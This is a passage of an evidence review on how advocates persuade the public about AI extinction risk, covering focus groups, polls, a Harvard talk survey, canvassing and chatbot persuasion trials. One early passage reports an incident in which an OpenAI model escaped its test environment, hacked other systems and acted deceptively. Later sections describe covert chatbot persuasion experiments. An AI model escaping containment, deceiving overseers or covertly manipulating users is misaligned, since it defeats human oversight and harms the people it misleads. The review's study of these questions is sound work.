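Warnings from the heads of AI companies are hard to take at face value because they can also help the companies' business. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that describing AI as powerful and dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money.

In August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. People began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* as films that were coming true, rather than as a reason to dismiss the danger.

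The incident may not account for the whole improvement, because Engagious changed other things too. The new script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think applied to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would have to randomly assign people to two scripts that differed only in the passage about it.

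Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or who paid for the research. Suppose there were four groups of ten, and 28 of the 40 participants supported a "kill switch" for AI. That would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if the researchers had chosen everyone at random. For a group of ten conservative men, the margin would be about 28 points. Focus groups are rarely random samples, and members influence one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. Researchers can use the tests to learn why an argument fails with some conservatives, but not to estimate what share reject it.

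In July, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a way to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

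Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred these specific measures to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

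Larger surveys have also found support for specific safeguards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. When asked to choose between policies, they preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar result shortly before the midterm elections. Unlike the dial tests, these surveys can estimate how many people support a measure. The dial tests suggest that fear of catastrophe is only one of the supporters' reasons.

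### Tests of the optimistic case

Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, which did badly. Participants didn't believe its claims that health, food production and the economy would improve exponentially, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious doesn't say who wrote this script, and companies that stand to gain from AI might have written a better one.

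Part of the difficulty is who makes the promise. In a March survey of 2,716 Americans by Blue Rose Research, only 36% trusted the claim by government and technology leaders that AI will create productivity that benefits everyone, while 56% did not. Even fewer, 26%, trusted the leaders' claim that AI won't cause widespread job losses, while 67% did not. In Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a British study that combined focus groups with a national survey, a former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

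Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports a survey of 2,004 British adults with a randomised control design. Across age groups and political divides, the prospect of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service was more persuasive than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society. Teneo is a consultancy that set out to help win the argument for AI, so its interest is the opposite of the safety campaigners', but it reached a similar conclusion that concrete messages are more persuasive, whether they concern a shorter wait for an operation or a lost job.

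Advocates have options besides frightening people and praising AI. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. This fits the earlier finding that fear works better when people believe something can be done, but the advice is mainly about bias and fairness. Advocates who think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe could only offer the hope that people will choose not to build it.

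### Whether the 2025 conclusion survives

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", and doubted that a direct approach was even viable. The conclusion has not held up in that strong form. Most Americans now tell pollsters they are concerned about AI threatening human survival, and headlines about extinction raised concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

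The dial tests suggest that the paper was partly right about why warnings of extinction fail. It named three psychological barriers, one of which was that the danger seems abstract because nobody has experienced losing control of AI. An executive's prediction did not make the danger concrete for conservatives, but a real escape did. Campaigners had no such incident to describe in October 2025, so the same theme might do better in a new ranking.

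The narrower claim that present harms are more likely to get people to act has held up better. Social Change Lab's trial supports it, and even the successful Engagious script covered jobs and children before catastrophe. But nobody seems to have compared that script with one that opens with extinction. Both the MaxDiff test and the British trial also took place before the warnings of September 2026.

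The best opening also depends on what the advocate wants people to support. Participants in the dial tests wanted incident reports and an off switch even if they didn't fear catastrophe, so a campaign for those measures may not need to mention extinction. An international halt to AI development is much harder to justify by pointing to electricity bills or chatbots that befriend children. MIRI wants such a halt, so it has a stronger reason than most groups to talk about extinction from the start.

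## Talks and conversations as a means of persuasion

People at a talk or in a conversation can ask questions and raise objections, which someone watching a film can't do. Only one published study seems to have measured views on extinction from AI before and after a live event. The audience rated the risk higher afterwards, but the study had no control group. Stronger experiments on other subjects show that a conversation can change attitudes for months, though usually only slightly. Their results differ on whether stories or facts are more persuasive.

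### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His talk took about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then discussed it with him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand and asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and may understand human values better.

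*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports an optional, anonymous survey of attendees before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

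About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and the researchers matched 89 people who had answered both. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The mean is a better guide to the size of the change than the median, which rose from 50% to 70%, because the middle ranges are 20 points wide and a few people moving up one range can shift the median that far.

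| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Change in mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | –4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. All the groups began with similar estimates, so different starting points don't explain this. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds may have decided that they had known little beforehand. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to show that the discussion reassured experts.

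The event also made people more confident in their estimates, with the share who were very or completely confident rising from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, though strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no questions about a pause or any other policy.

Kestin and Soares conclude that a public event can "meaningfully shift risk perceptions". Chance is very unlikely to explain their result. They calculate that the result is 3,734 times as probable if most people who change their answer move up, in the proportion observed, as it is if they are equally likely to move up or down. But this ratio doesn't show why people moved up, and it would be just as high if all 29 who raised their estimates had done so to please the speaker.

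The survey had no control group, but outside news is very unlikely to have caused the change, because only about an hour passed between the two sets of answers. A demand effect, where people give the answers they think the researchers want, is much more plausible, even though the survey was anonymous.

Kestin and Soares think people really changed their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But the correlation was modest, at 0.29, and a good speaker can make people feel sure temporarily, and nobody surveyed the audience again later.

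Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise among all 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Those forty would have had to lower their estimates by 14 points on average to cancel the rise. This seems unlikely, though people who disliked the talk may have been the most likely to leave early.

The audience was also unusual. Even before the talk, its mean estimate was about three times the 16.2% mean among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. In the audience, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study therefore can't show how a sceptical audience would react.

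Soares helped to evaluate his own talk, which promoted a cause he leads as president of MIRI. The paper reports the experts' result and most of these weaknesses, but an evaluation by an independent team would be more convincing. If a similar event were oversubscribed, the organisers could allocate places by lottery, and researchers could question winners and losers a month later in what looked like an unrelated poll. This would provide a control group and reduce demand effects, though all the participants would still be people who wanted to attend.

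### Deep canvassing

Political scientists have tested deep canvassing, in which canvassers have longer, non-judgemental conversations on the doorstep or by telephone and both sides share personal experience. These trials concern prejudice, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied conversations in Miami, where campaigners feared a backlash against a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. In conversations lasting about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how this might resemble a transgender person's experience. A control group talked about recycling instead. Across both groups, 501 people came to the door, and the researchers later sent them surveys that appeared unrelated to the visit.

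The conversations made people about ten points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that pollsters use to measure attitudes to groups. The change lasted at least three months. By comparison, Americans became 8.5 points warmer towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012.

The effect on support for the law is less certain. Canvassed voters were no more supportive of it in the first two surveys. The researchers suspected that many people didn't know the word "transgender". After they added a definition, canvassed voters were 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. They remained more supportive after everyone had watched an attack advertisement, and again at three months, but these two later differences are statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test.

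Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested which part of a canvassing conversation persuades people. Canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to voters about unauthorised immigrants before the 2018 midterm elections. Some voters heard only arguments, while others also exchanged stories with the canvasser, including one about a time when someone had shown them compassion.

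The full conversation improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations on average over more than four months. If half of the control group held a favourable view, about 53% of the canvassed group would. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. Conversations with stories averaged 11 minutes rather than five, so the extra time might have helped, though longer conversations were no more effective in a second experiment. In a third experiment, telephone conversations had about half the effect.

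These averages include people who opened the door and then refused to talk. Among those who began the full conversation about immigrants, the effect was about 0.12 standard deviations. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) provides evidence for the value of "perspective-getting", which means hearing about another person's experience.

Listening seems to matter less for persuasion than canvassers believe. *Listen for a change?* describes an experiment in which professional canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether they listened carefully and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the effect lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of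 the canvasser and consider the issue more carefully, but the story was just as persuasive without it.

Nobody seems to have tested deep canvassing on AI risk. A canvasser discussing immigration can tell a true story about an immigrant they know. For superintelligence, the nearest equivalents are probably the canvasser's account of how they came to worry and stories about real incidents. Canvassers would also face less opposition, since most Americans already support safety standards for AI.

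### Climate conversations among friends and family

Friends might be more or less persuasive than canvassers, who are strangers. For *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science* (2019), Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues surveyed 1,263 randomly sampled Americans in early 2015 and 905 of them again about seven months later. Both times, the researchers asked people how often they discussed global warming with family and friends, and what percentage of climate scientists they thought believed humans were causing it.

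People who discussed global warming more in the first survey gave higher estimates of scientific agreement in the second, even after the researchers controlled for estimates in the first. The standardised coefficient was 0.08, meaning that one standard deviation more discussion predicted perceived agreement 0.08 standard deviations higher. ScienceAlert converted this to two to three percentage points. People who perceived more agreement also went on to discuss global warming more, and Goldberg and colleagues describe this two-way link as a feedback loop.

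The paper's title is too strong, because no one was randomly assigned to have a conversation. A person who was becoming interested in the climate in early 2015 might have talked about it more and also read more about it over the following months, and the reading could explain the whole result. The survey also didn't record who started the conversations or what anyone said, so the people who learned something may have been the ones doing the talking.

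The analogy with AI is weaker still because people learned that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing global warming. A friend can pass this on in one sentence. AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. In the 2023 survey, half of respondents put the probability at 5% or less, while the mean was 16.2%. A friend could accurately say that many experts take the risk seriously, but this is less decisive than a consensus.

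### What chatbot trials show about facts and rapport

Researchers can now use chatbots to hold thousands of persuasive conversations and vary one feature of them at a time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand did this in *Just the Facts* (2026) with Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it, and rated it again.

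| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 points |
| Participants know in advance that the chatbot will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Chatbot aims to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| Chatbot's replies are about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Chatbot tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

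Only removing evidence clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the chatbot relied much more on stories and metaphors and somewhat more on appeals to empathy, but these worked less well. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so a friendly tone or a hidden aim might still make a modest difference.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also found that facts worked best. Their three experiments had 76,977 British participants and covered 707 political issues. Chatbots told to focus on information moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive. Chatbots that imitated deep canvassing did worse than both. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

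This seems to contradict the doorstep trials, in which arguments had no effect without stories. One explanation is that a chatbot has no experiences to share, so its imitation of deep canvassing lacks the most important part. Another is that Kalla and Broockman wanted to change how people felt about a group, while Costello and colleagues wanted people to give up a false belief.

Disagreements about extinction are probably closer to factual disagreements, since Koçak and colleagues found that few of those among podcast guests were about values. Facts should therefore matter, but people can rarely recall as many as a chatbot can. The standard chatbot in the conspiracy experiment made about 26 factual claims per conversation. It could also draw on strong evidence that a theory was false, whereas much of the case about superintelligence rests on disputed forecasts.

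The evidence is less clear on whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message does. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a six-turn conversation about immigration or schools did no better than one generic message. Both the conversation and the message shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

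The amount of information may explain part of the difference, because conversations in the British experiments averaged nine minutes and could contain far more than 200 words. Argyle and colleagues also tested motivational interviewing, in which the chatbot offered no new information and asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change. It was often the least effective approach, although they had expected it to be the best.

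When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in one of their experiments a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained.

Researchers pay people to have these conversations, which may not happen otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot argued in passing against the user's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks. A single open conversation about universal basic income moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

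The researchers tried to create more openings by suggesting economic topics, but 40% of users in the covert group never encountered the argument. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them would be only about 0.06 standard deviations. The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Still, it suggests that an advocate who occasionally mentions superintelligence when talking about jobs may achieve little, and that asking a friend for a proper conversation would be more effective if the friend agreed.

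### What the guides recommend

The Center for AI Safety recommends starting with values everybody shares, such as wanting technology to be reliable, and using ordinary words. It advises advocates to say "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment", and to explain how they became worried instead of reciting a script. It also suggests listening first, because a fear of unemployment may be partly a fear of losing control over one's life, which gives the advocate a natural way to bring up the larger risk.

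*Talking to friends and the public*, by the campaign group ControlAI, gives similar advice but more ready-made material. It compares AI with bridges and aeroplanes, which engineers have to prove safe, and recommends quoting AI executives and prominent scientists. It advises speakers to acknowledge a sceptic's point and then "build a bridge" back to the core message.

*How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat* focuses more on the individual listener. The post advises readers to work out which fact the listener is missing, supply it and leave out anything the listener doesn't want to know. It also advises them to be completely honest and to withdraw any claim that turns out to be slightly wrong.

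None of the guides cites a trial of its advice, and nobody seems to have tested any of it in conversations about extinction. The closest evidence is as follows:

| Recommendation | Closest evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Start from shared values or existing concerns | Chatbots that recast an issue in moral terms did worse than those simply told to be persuasive (Hackenburg and colleagues) | None so far |
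| Avoid jargon | No direct trial | Untested |
| Listen first | People liked good listeners more but were no more persuaded (*Listen for a change?*) | Not as a means of persuasion |
| Tell a personal story | Exchanging stories reduced prejudice when arguments alone did not (Kalla and Broockman) | Yes, on other subjects |
| Use facts and real incidents | Removing facts cost the chatbot most of its effect (Costello and colleagues) | Yes, on other subjects |
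| Quote AI executives | Conservatives in the Engagious dial tests found their warnings unconvincing | Weak |
| Offer hope and something to do | Frightening messages worked better when people believed they could act | Yes, mostly in health campaigns |
| Be honest about uncertainty | No direct trial | Untested |

The advice on jargon is sensible even without a trial. In Miami, the effect on support for the law appeared only after the survey defined "transgender", and far fewer people have heard of "alignment" than "transgender". Starting from existing concerns may also work better than the table suggests, because moral reframing is only one way to do it.

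Listening can be worthwhile for other reasons. A speaker who listens is more likely to answer a friend's actual objection, and the friend may be more willing to discuss the subject again. The experiment on listening used trained canvassers with a prepared story, so it did not test whether listening helps people choose what to say.

The individual advocate sees a practical reason to be honest, since people worried about AI can win only because the truth is on their side. The chatbot experiments don't support this optimism, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Honesty is still the right policy with a friend, but it may not be the most persuasive one.

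It is also risky to assume that a doubtful listener must be missing a fact, because a speaker who keeps looking for that fact may not notice a good objection. The assumption is often true of newcomers, whose views changed most at Harvard.

### Forums where people hear both sides

In a deliberative poll, organisers invite a random sample of people with differing views to structured discussions of policy questions, and survey them before and after. The organisers want to learn what the public would think given time to consider an issue, not to win support for one answer, so a change of opinion is less likely to come from a one-sided presentation.

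Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) ran a deliberative forum on AI with Meta. It reported some substantial and statistically significant changes of opinion, and participants in every country rated the event at least eight out of ten. In some of these polls, participants became more optimistic about AI rather than more worried. Advocates who want a better-informed public should be willing to accept that result.

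In October 2025 the laboratory held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on AI. Unlike the Harvard study, it had control groups, so the organisers could separate the effects of deliberation from those of outside events. However, the law covers algorithms that make decisions about consumers, a very different subject from losing control of superintelligence. Another series of forums, held with technology companies, deals with AI agents. Alice Siu of the laboratory told Stanford CDDRL that more companies would join in 2026.

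One experiment did address AI safety. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods: arguing their case in a discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public, having an AI agent argue for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget.

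People's policy views changed under all three methods, but more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. Most also preferred to take part themselves. The larger change suggests that arguing about AI policy shifts people's opinions more than delegating the argument does. However, the other speakers were machines, and the participants' task was to divide a budget for AI safety, which assumes that AI safety deserves funding.

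### Whether persuasion treats friends as targets

Some people would object to using tested persuasion techniques on friends. One advocate tells readers to practise on an Uber driver, a professor, a friend or a family member. A sister who learned that a heartfelt talk had been practice might reasonably feel used. The Center for AI Safety similarly warns that people "shut down" when someone treats them as a "potential convert". Kalla and Broockman cite psychological theories that people resist persuasion partly because they dislike feeling vulnerable to manipulation.

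Goldberg and colleagues point out that people who never discuss global warming may not learn important facts about it, or "that close friends and family care about the issue". Similarly, someone who believes AI could kill their friends within a few years, but stays silent to avoid awkwardness, withholds both a warning and the fact that they are afraid.

This reply justifies telling a friend what you believe, but not every means of convincing them. A useful test is whether the speaker would be happy to explain the technique to the friend. Giving evidence and truthfully describing how the speaker became worried both pass easily. ControlAI's bridging technique does less well, because a friend who has raised a serious objection wants an answer to it. It would be worse to ask a friend about a painful memory mainly because such questions helped canvassers in Miami.

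Being open about trying to persuade someone may barely reduce the effect. Costello and colleagues found no clear loss of persuasion when participants knew that the chatbot was meant to change their minds, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning beforehand made people harder to persuade. The two results are compatible, because Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy beliefs was too small to detect a modest loss. Friends also have more reason than paid participants to say that they would rather talk about something else.

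## Campaigns, protests and elections: does advocacy move opinion outside experiments?

Outside an experiment, people can ignore a message, forget it or hear the opposite the next day. Research suggests that election campaigns' direct appeals rarely change votes, and that protests can shift opinion for or against their cause. The effects of campaigns about AI are hard to isolate because new products and alarming news arrived at the same time. Few voters seem to have chosen a candidate because of AI in the American midterm elections of November 2026, but the results may still change policy because they changed what politicians expect voters to reward.

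### What election campaigns achieve

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine of their own, which they ran with a national canvassing organisation in 2015 and 2016. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Replies from rival campaigns don't explain this result, because an opponent couldn't tell who was in the control group and so couldn't aim its replies only at everyone else.

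Kalla and Broockman think that by election day voters have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them, and that most can choose by party. Campaign contact many months before an election often persuaded people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded before the vote. Close to election day, the same tactics usually had no effect, even when measured immediately.

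Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measure votes, where voters have no party label to guide their choice. They also had some success in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find voters who might care. In a short research summary, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that the canvassing organisation used early experiments to find such voters. In the presidential race in one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual way of choosing whom to visit.

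These trials apply to AI only by analogy, because they measured votes rather than policy attitudes. A doorstep conversation might persuade someone to favour safety tests for AI without changing which party they vote for. Views on AI also follow party less closely than votes do, so a campaign about AI policy may be more like a ballot-measure campaign. It would lose that advantage if the parties took opposite sides on AI.

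Political advertisements shift opinion slightly in survey experiments. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 randomised experiments and found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on one commercial platform in 2018 and 2020. These experiments tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. The archive was complete, so it included the failures that campaigns and journals tend to leave out.

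Some advertisements were slightly more persuasive than others, but Hewitt and colleagues found that common theories of persuasion did not reliably predict which would work. Campaigns therefore have to test their advertisements, and the richest gain most from testing because they can show the best one to the most people. *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* (2024) reports that the researchers think choosing an above-average advertisement could still decide a close election.

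The two sets of results are compatible because a field experiment on leaflets includes people who threw the leaflet away, and any effect has to last until the vote.

### What protest achieves

Most people learn about a protest from the news, so a few hundred protesters can reach far more people than a few hundred canvassers. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Non-violent protests, especially when the police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, increased news coverage of civil rights and influenced public opinion and speeches in Congress. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

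Violence by protesters had the opposite effect, because newspapers and politicians then talked about crime and disorder instead of rights. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. Rain keeps people from rioting by keeping them indoors, but a wet week in April is unlikely to affect how a county votes in November in any other way. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, and that this probably tipped the presidential election.

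Trippenbach and colleagues cite Wasow's work as evidence that mobilising the public can put an issue on the political agenda. The civil rights protests Wasow studied are an imperfect model for AI. Those protesters were demanding rights that the law or the police denied them, and photographs of officers beating them made the injustice obvious. A march outside an AI company's office doesn't produce comparable images.

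In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a movement's moderates benefit from having radicals beside them or share the blame. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People who read about a radical group as well as a moderate one supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less extreme than the radical one. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical demands did not.

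If the same holds for AI, MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt would not by itself make safety standards look moderate. A group that smashed windows might, but Wasow's results suggest that violence can also turn voters against the cause. The experiments also gave people descriptions of the groups instead of exposing them to weeks of news coverage.

### How a real effect vanishes in the population

Suppose 10 million of America's 260 million adults see a film about AI risk. The film raises support for a pause by five percentage points among viewers, and half of the effect lasts. National support then rises by (10/260) × 5 × 0.5, or about 0.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change this small, pollsters would have to question about four million people before the film and another four million afterwards.

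The true figure could be lower, because people who choose to watch such a film are more likely to support a pause already. It could also be somewhat higher if viewers talk about the film with others. If each viewer told two other people, support among those people rose by one point, and half of that rise lasted, national support would rise by another 0.04 points.

News that reaches nearly everyone can shift national opinion as much as the film did while being much less persuasive. An incident that 90% of adults hear about would match the film if it moved them by only a fifth of a point on average. If it were as persuasive as the film, it would shift national opinion by more than two points. Researchers can measure the film's effect cleanly in a trial, although it is too small to see in a national poll. But when everybody hears the same news, there is no unexposed group for comparison, so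 even if the polls move, researchers can't easily separate the effect of the news from that of everything else that happened that month.

A film can still matter without moving the national average. In the example, it leaves 250,000 more people in favour of a pause. If one in a hundred of them wrote to Congress, members of the House would receive about six letters each on average. If those 2,500 people were spread evenly across only five districts, each of the five members would receive 500 letters and might well notice.

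### The letters of 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause, and no leading laboratory announced one. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement meant to show that prominent scientists and executives took the risk of extinction seriously. The list of signatories was enough to show this, and the statement didn't ask for any particular policy.

The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share of officials who expected AI's overall impact to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. Their support for government regulation of AI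 rose from 56% to 74%, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of roughly 12 to 24 points.

Neither survey can show what the letters contributed. Pew and the survey of officials each had one round before the letter and the release of GPT-4 and one after, and the officials' first round also came before ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT as a likely cause but say they can't rule out other influences. The new models also helped prompt the letters, and could have changed opinion without them.

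Trippenbach and colleagues call the Center for AI Safety's statement the most successful effort of its kind at attracting attention, though few people searched for "AI extinction" afterwards. The letters may have mainly influenced people who already followed the subject. An official who reads that hundreds of scientists fear extinction doesn't need to search for the term, and may find it easier to raise the issue with colleagues.

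### The book and the superintelligence statement

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller after it came out in September 2025, but sales don't measure what readers thought of it. Even a very persuasive book has little direct effect on national opinion. If 200,000 Americans read it, and their support for a halt rose by ten percentage points, and half of that increase lasted, national support would rise by about 0.004 points. A book can reach many more people through reviews, interviews and events such as the Harvard talk, so counting only readers understates its influence.

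Quinnipiac's polls found Americans more pessimistic about AI in March 2026 than in April 2025. The book came out during that period, but so did the 80,000 Hours film about AI 2027, reports of suicides linked to chatbots and, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. The polls can't show how much each contributed to the increase in pessimism, and much of it may have come from people's experience with AI.

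The institute released a poll with its statement, but respondents had answered before they could have read it, so the poll couldn't show whether the statement changed anyone's mind. Later polls don't help much because their questions differ. In September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 1,000 registered voters, and Mousicos reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The institute's February survey had found 69% support for a conditional prohibition, which some people may favor even if they don't oppose building superintelligence outright. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that support for a ban fell.

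The statement's 134,000 signatures are also a weak guide to public opinion. Even if all the signatories are American, they make up only about one in 2,000 American adults. Advertising can also recruit supporters cheaply. Transformer reported in 2026 that Build American AI, a pro-industry group, was promoting a list of more than 500,000 supporters after spending at least half a million dollars on advertisements, or roughly a dollar per supporter. The names at the top of the institute's statement may have mattered more than the total. A politician who sees that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice agree has some reason to think that supporting a ban won't look partisan.

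### Protests, hunger strikes and *The AI Doc*

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. They wanted the companies to stop racing to build more powerful AI, but both companies carried on. A hunger strike lets one or two people attract attention that would otherwise require a crowd, which is useful to a movement whose marches have drawn a few hundred people at most.

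Counting press coverage of the hunger strikes doesn't show whether readers admired the strikers or thought them unbalanced. It is also unclear how the research on radical groups applies, because a hunger strike is extreme but harms only the striker, unlike the property destruction in the experiments. An effect on opinion is even harder to find because Yudkowsky and Soares published their book that same month.

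*The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Roher, who was about to become a father, asked pessimists, optimists and the heads of AI companies what kind of world his child would live in. His story gives a distant danger the personal connection that Trippenbach and colleagues thought extinction warnings lacked. Ticket sales can show how many people saw the film, but those people chose to see it and may already have been interested in the subject.

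That March was also a busy month for AI news. Transformer reported that the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and protesters marched to the company's office. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good barely changed between March and September, so there is no sign that the film had a large national effect, but a typical effect would have been far too small for the poll to detect.

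A better method may be to compare areas near cinemas that showed a film with areas further away. The economist Grant Jacobsen did this for *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's documentary about climate change, in *The Al Gore effect* (2011). In the two months after the film's release, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rose by 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas further away. There was little evidence that the people who bought offsets because of the film did so again a year later. Researchers could make the same comparison for *The AI Doc* using letters to Congress or donations to campaign groups, though streaming would blur the difference between areas.

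### ControlAI and legislators

ControlAI briefs British parliamentarians on the risk of extinction from AI and asks them to support a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 had supported it.

A politician's public commitment is better evidence than a view count, because the politician may have to defend it to colleagues and voters. But signing a statement is much easier than defying one's party to vote for a particular bill. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI risk are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who decline, and some might have spoken out anyway as AI became more prominent. The number who sign therefore doesn't show how many the briefings persuaded.

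ControlAI could test the effect of its briefing invitations at little cost. It could put 200 parliamentarians it has not yet approached in random order, invite the first 100 to a briefing and wait six months before inviting the rest. If the first group mentioned the risk in Parliament more often than the second during those six months, the invitations would be the most likely reason.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

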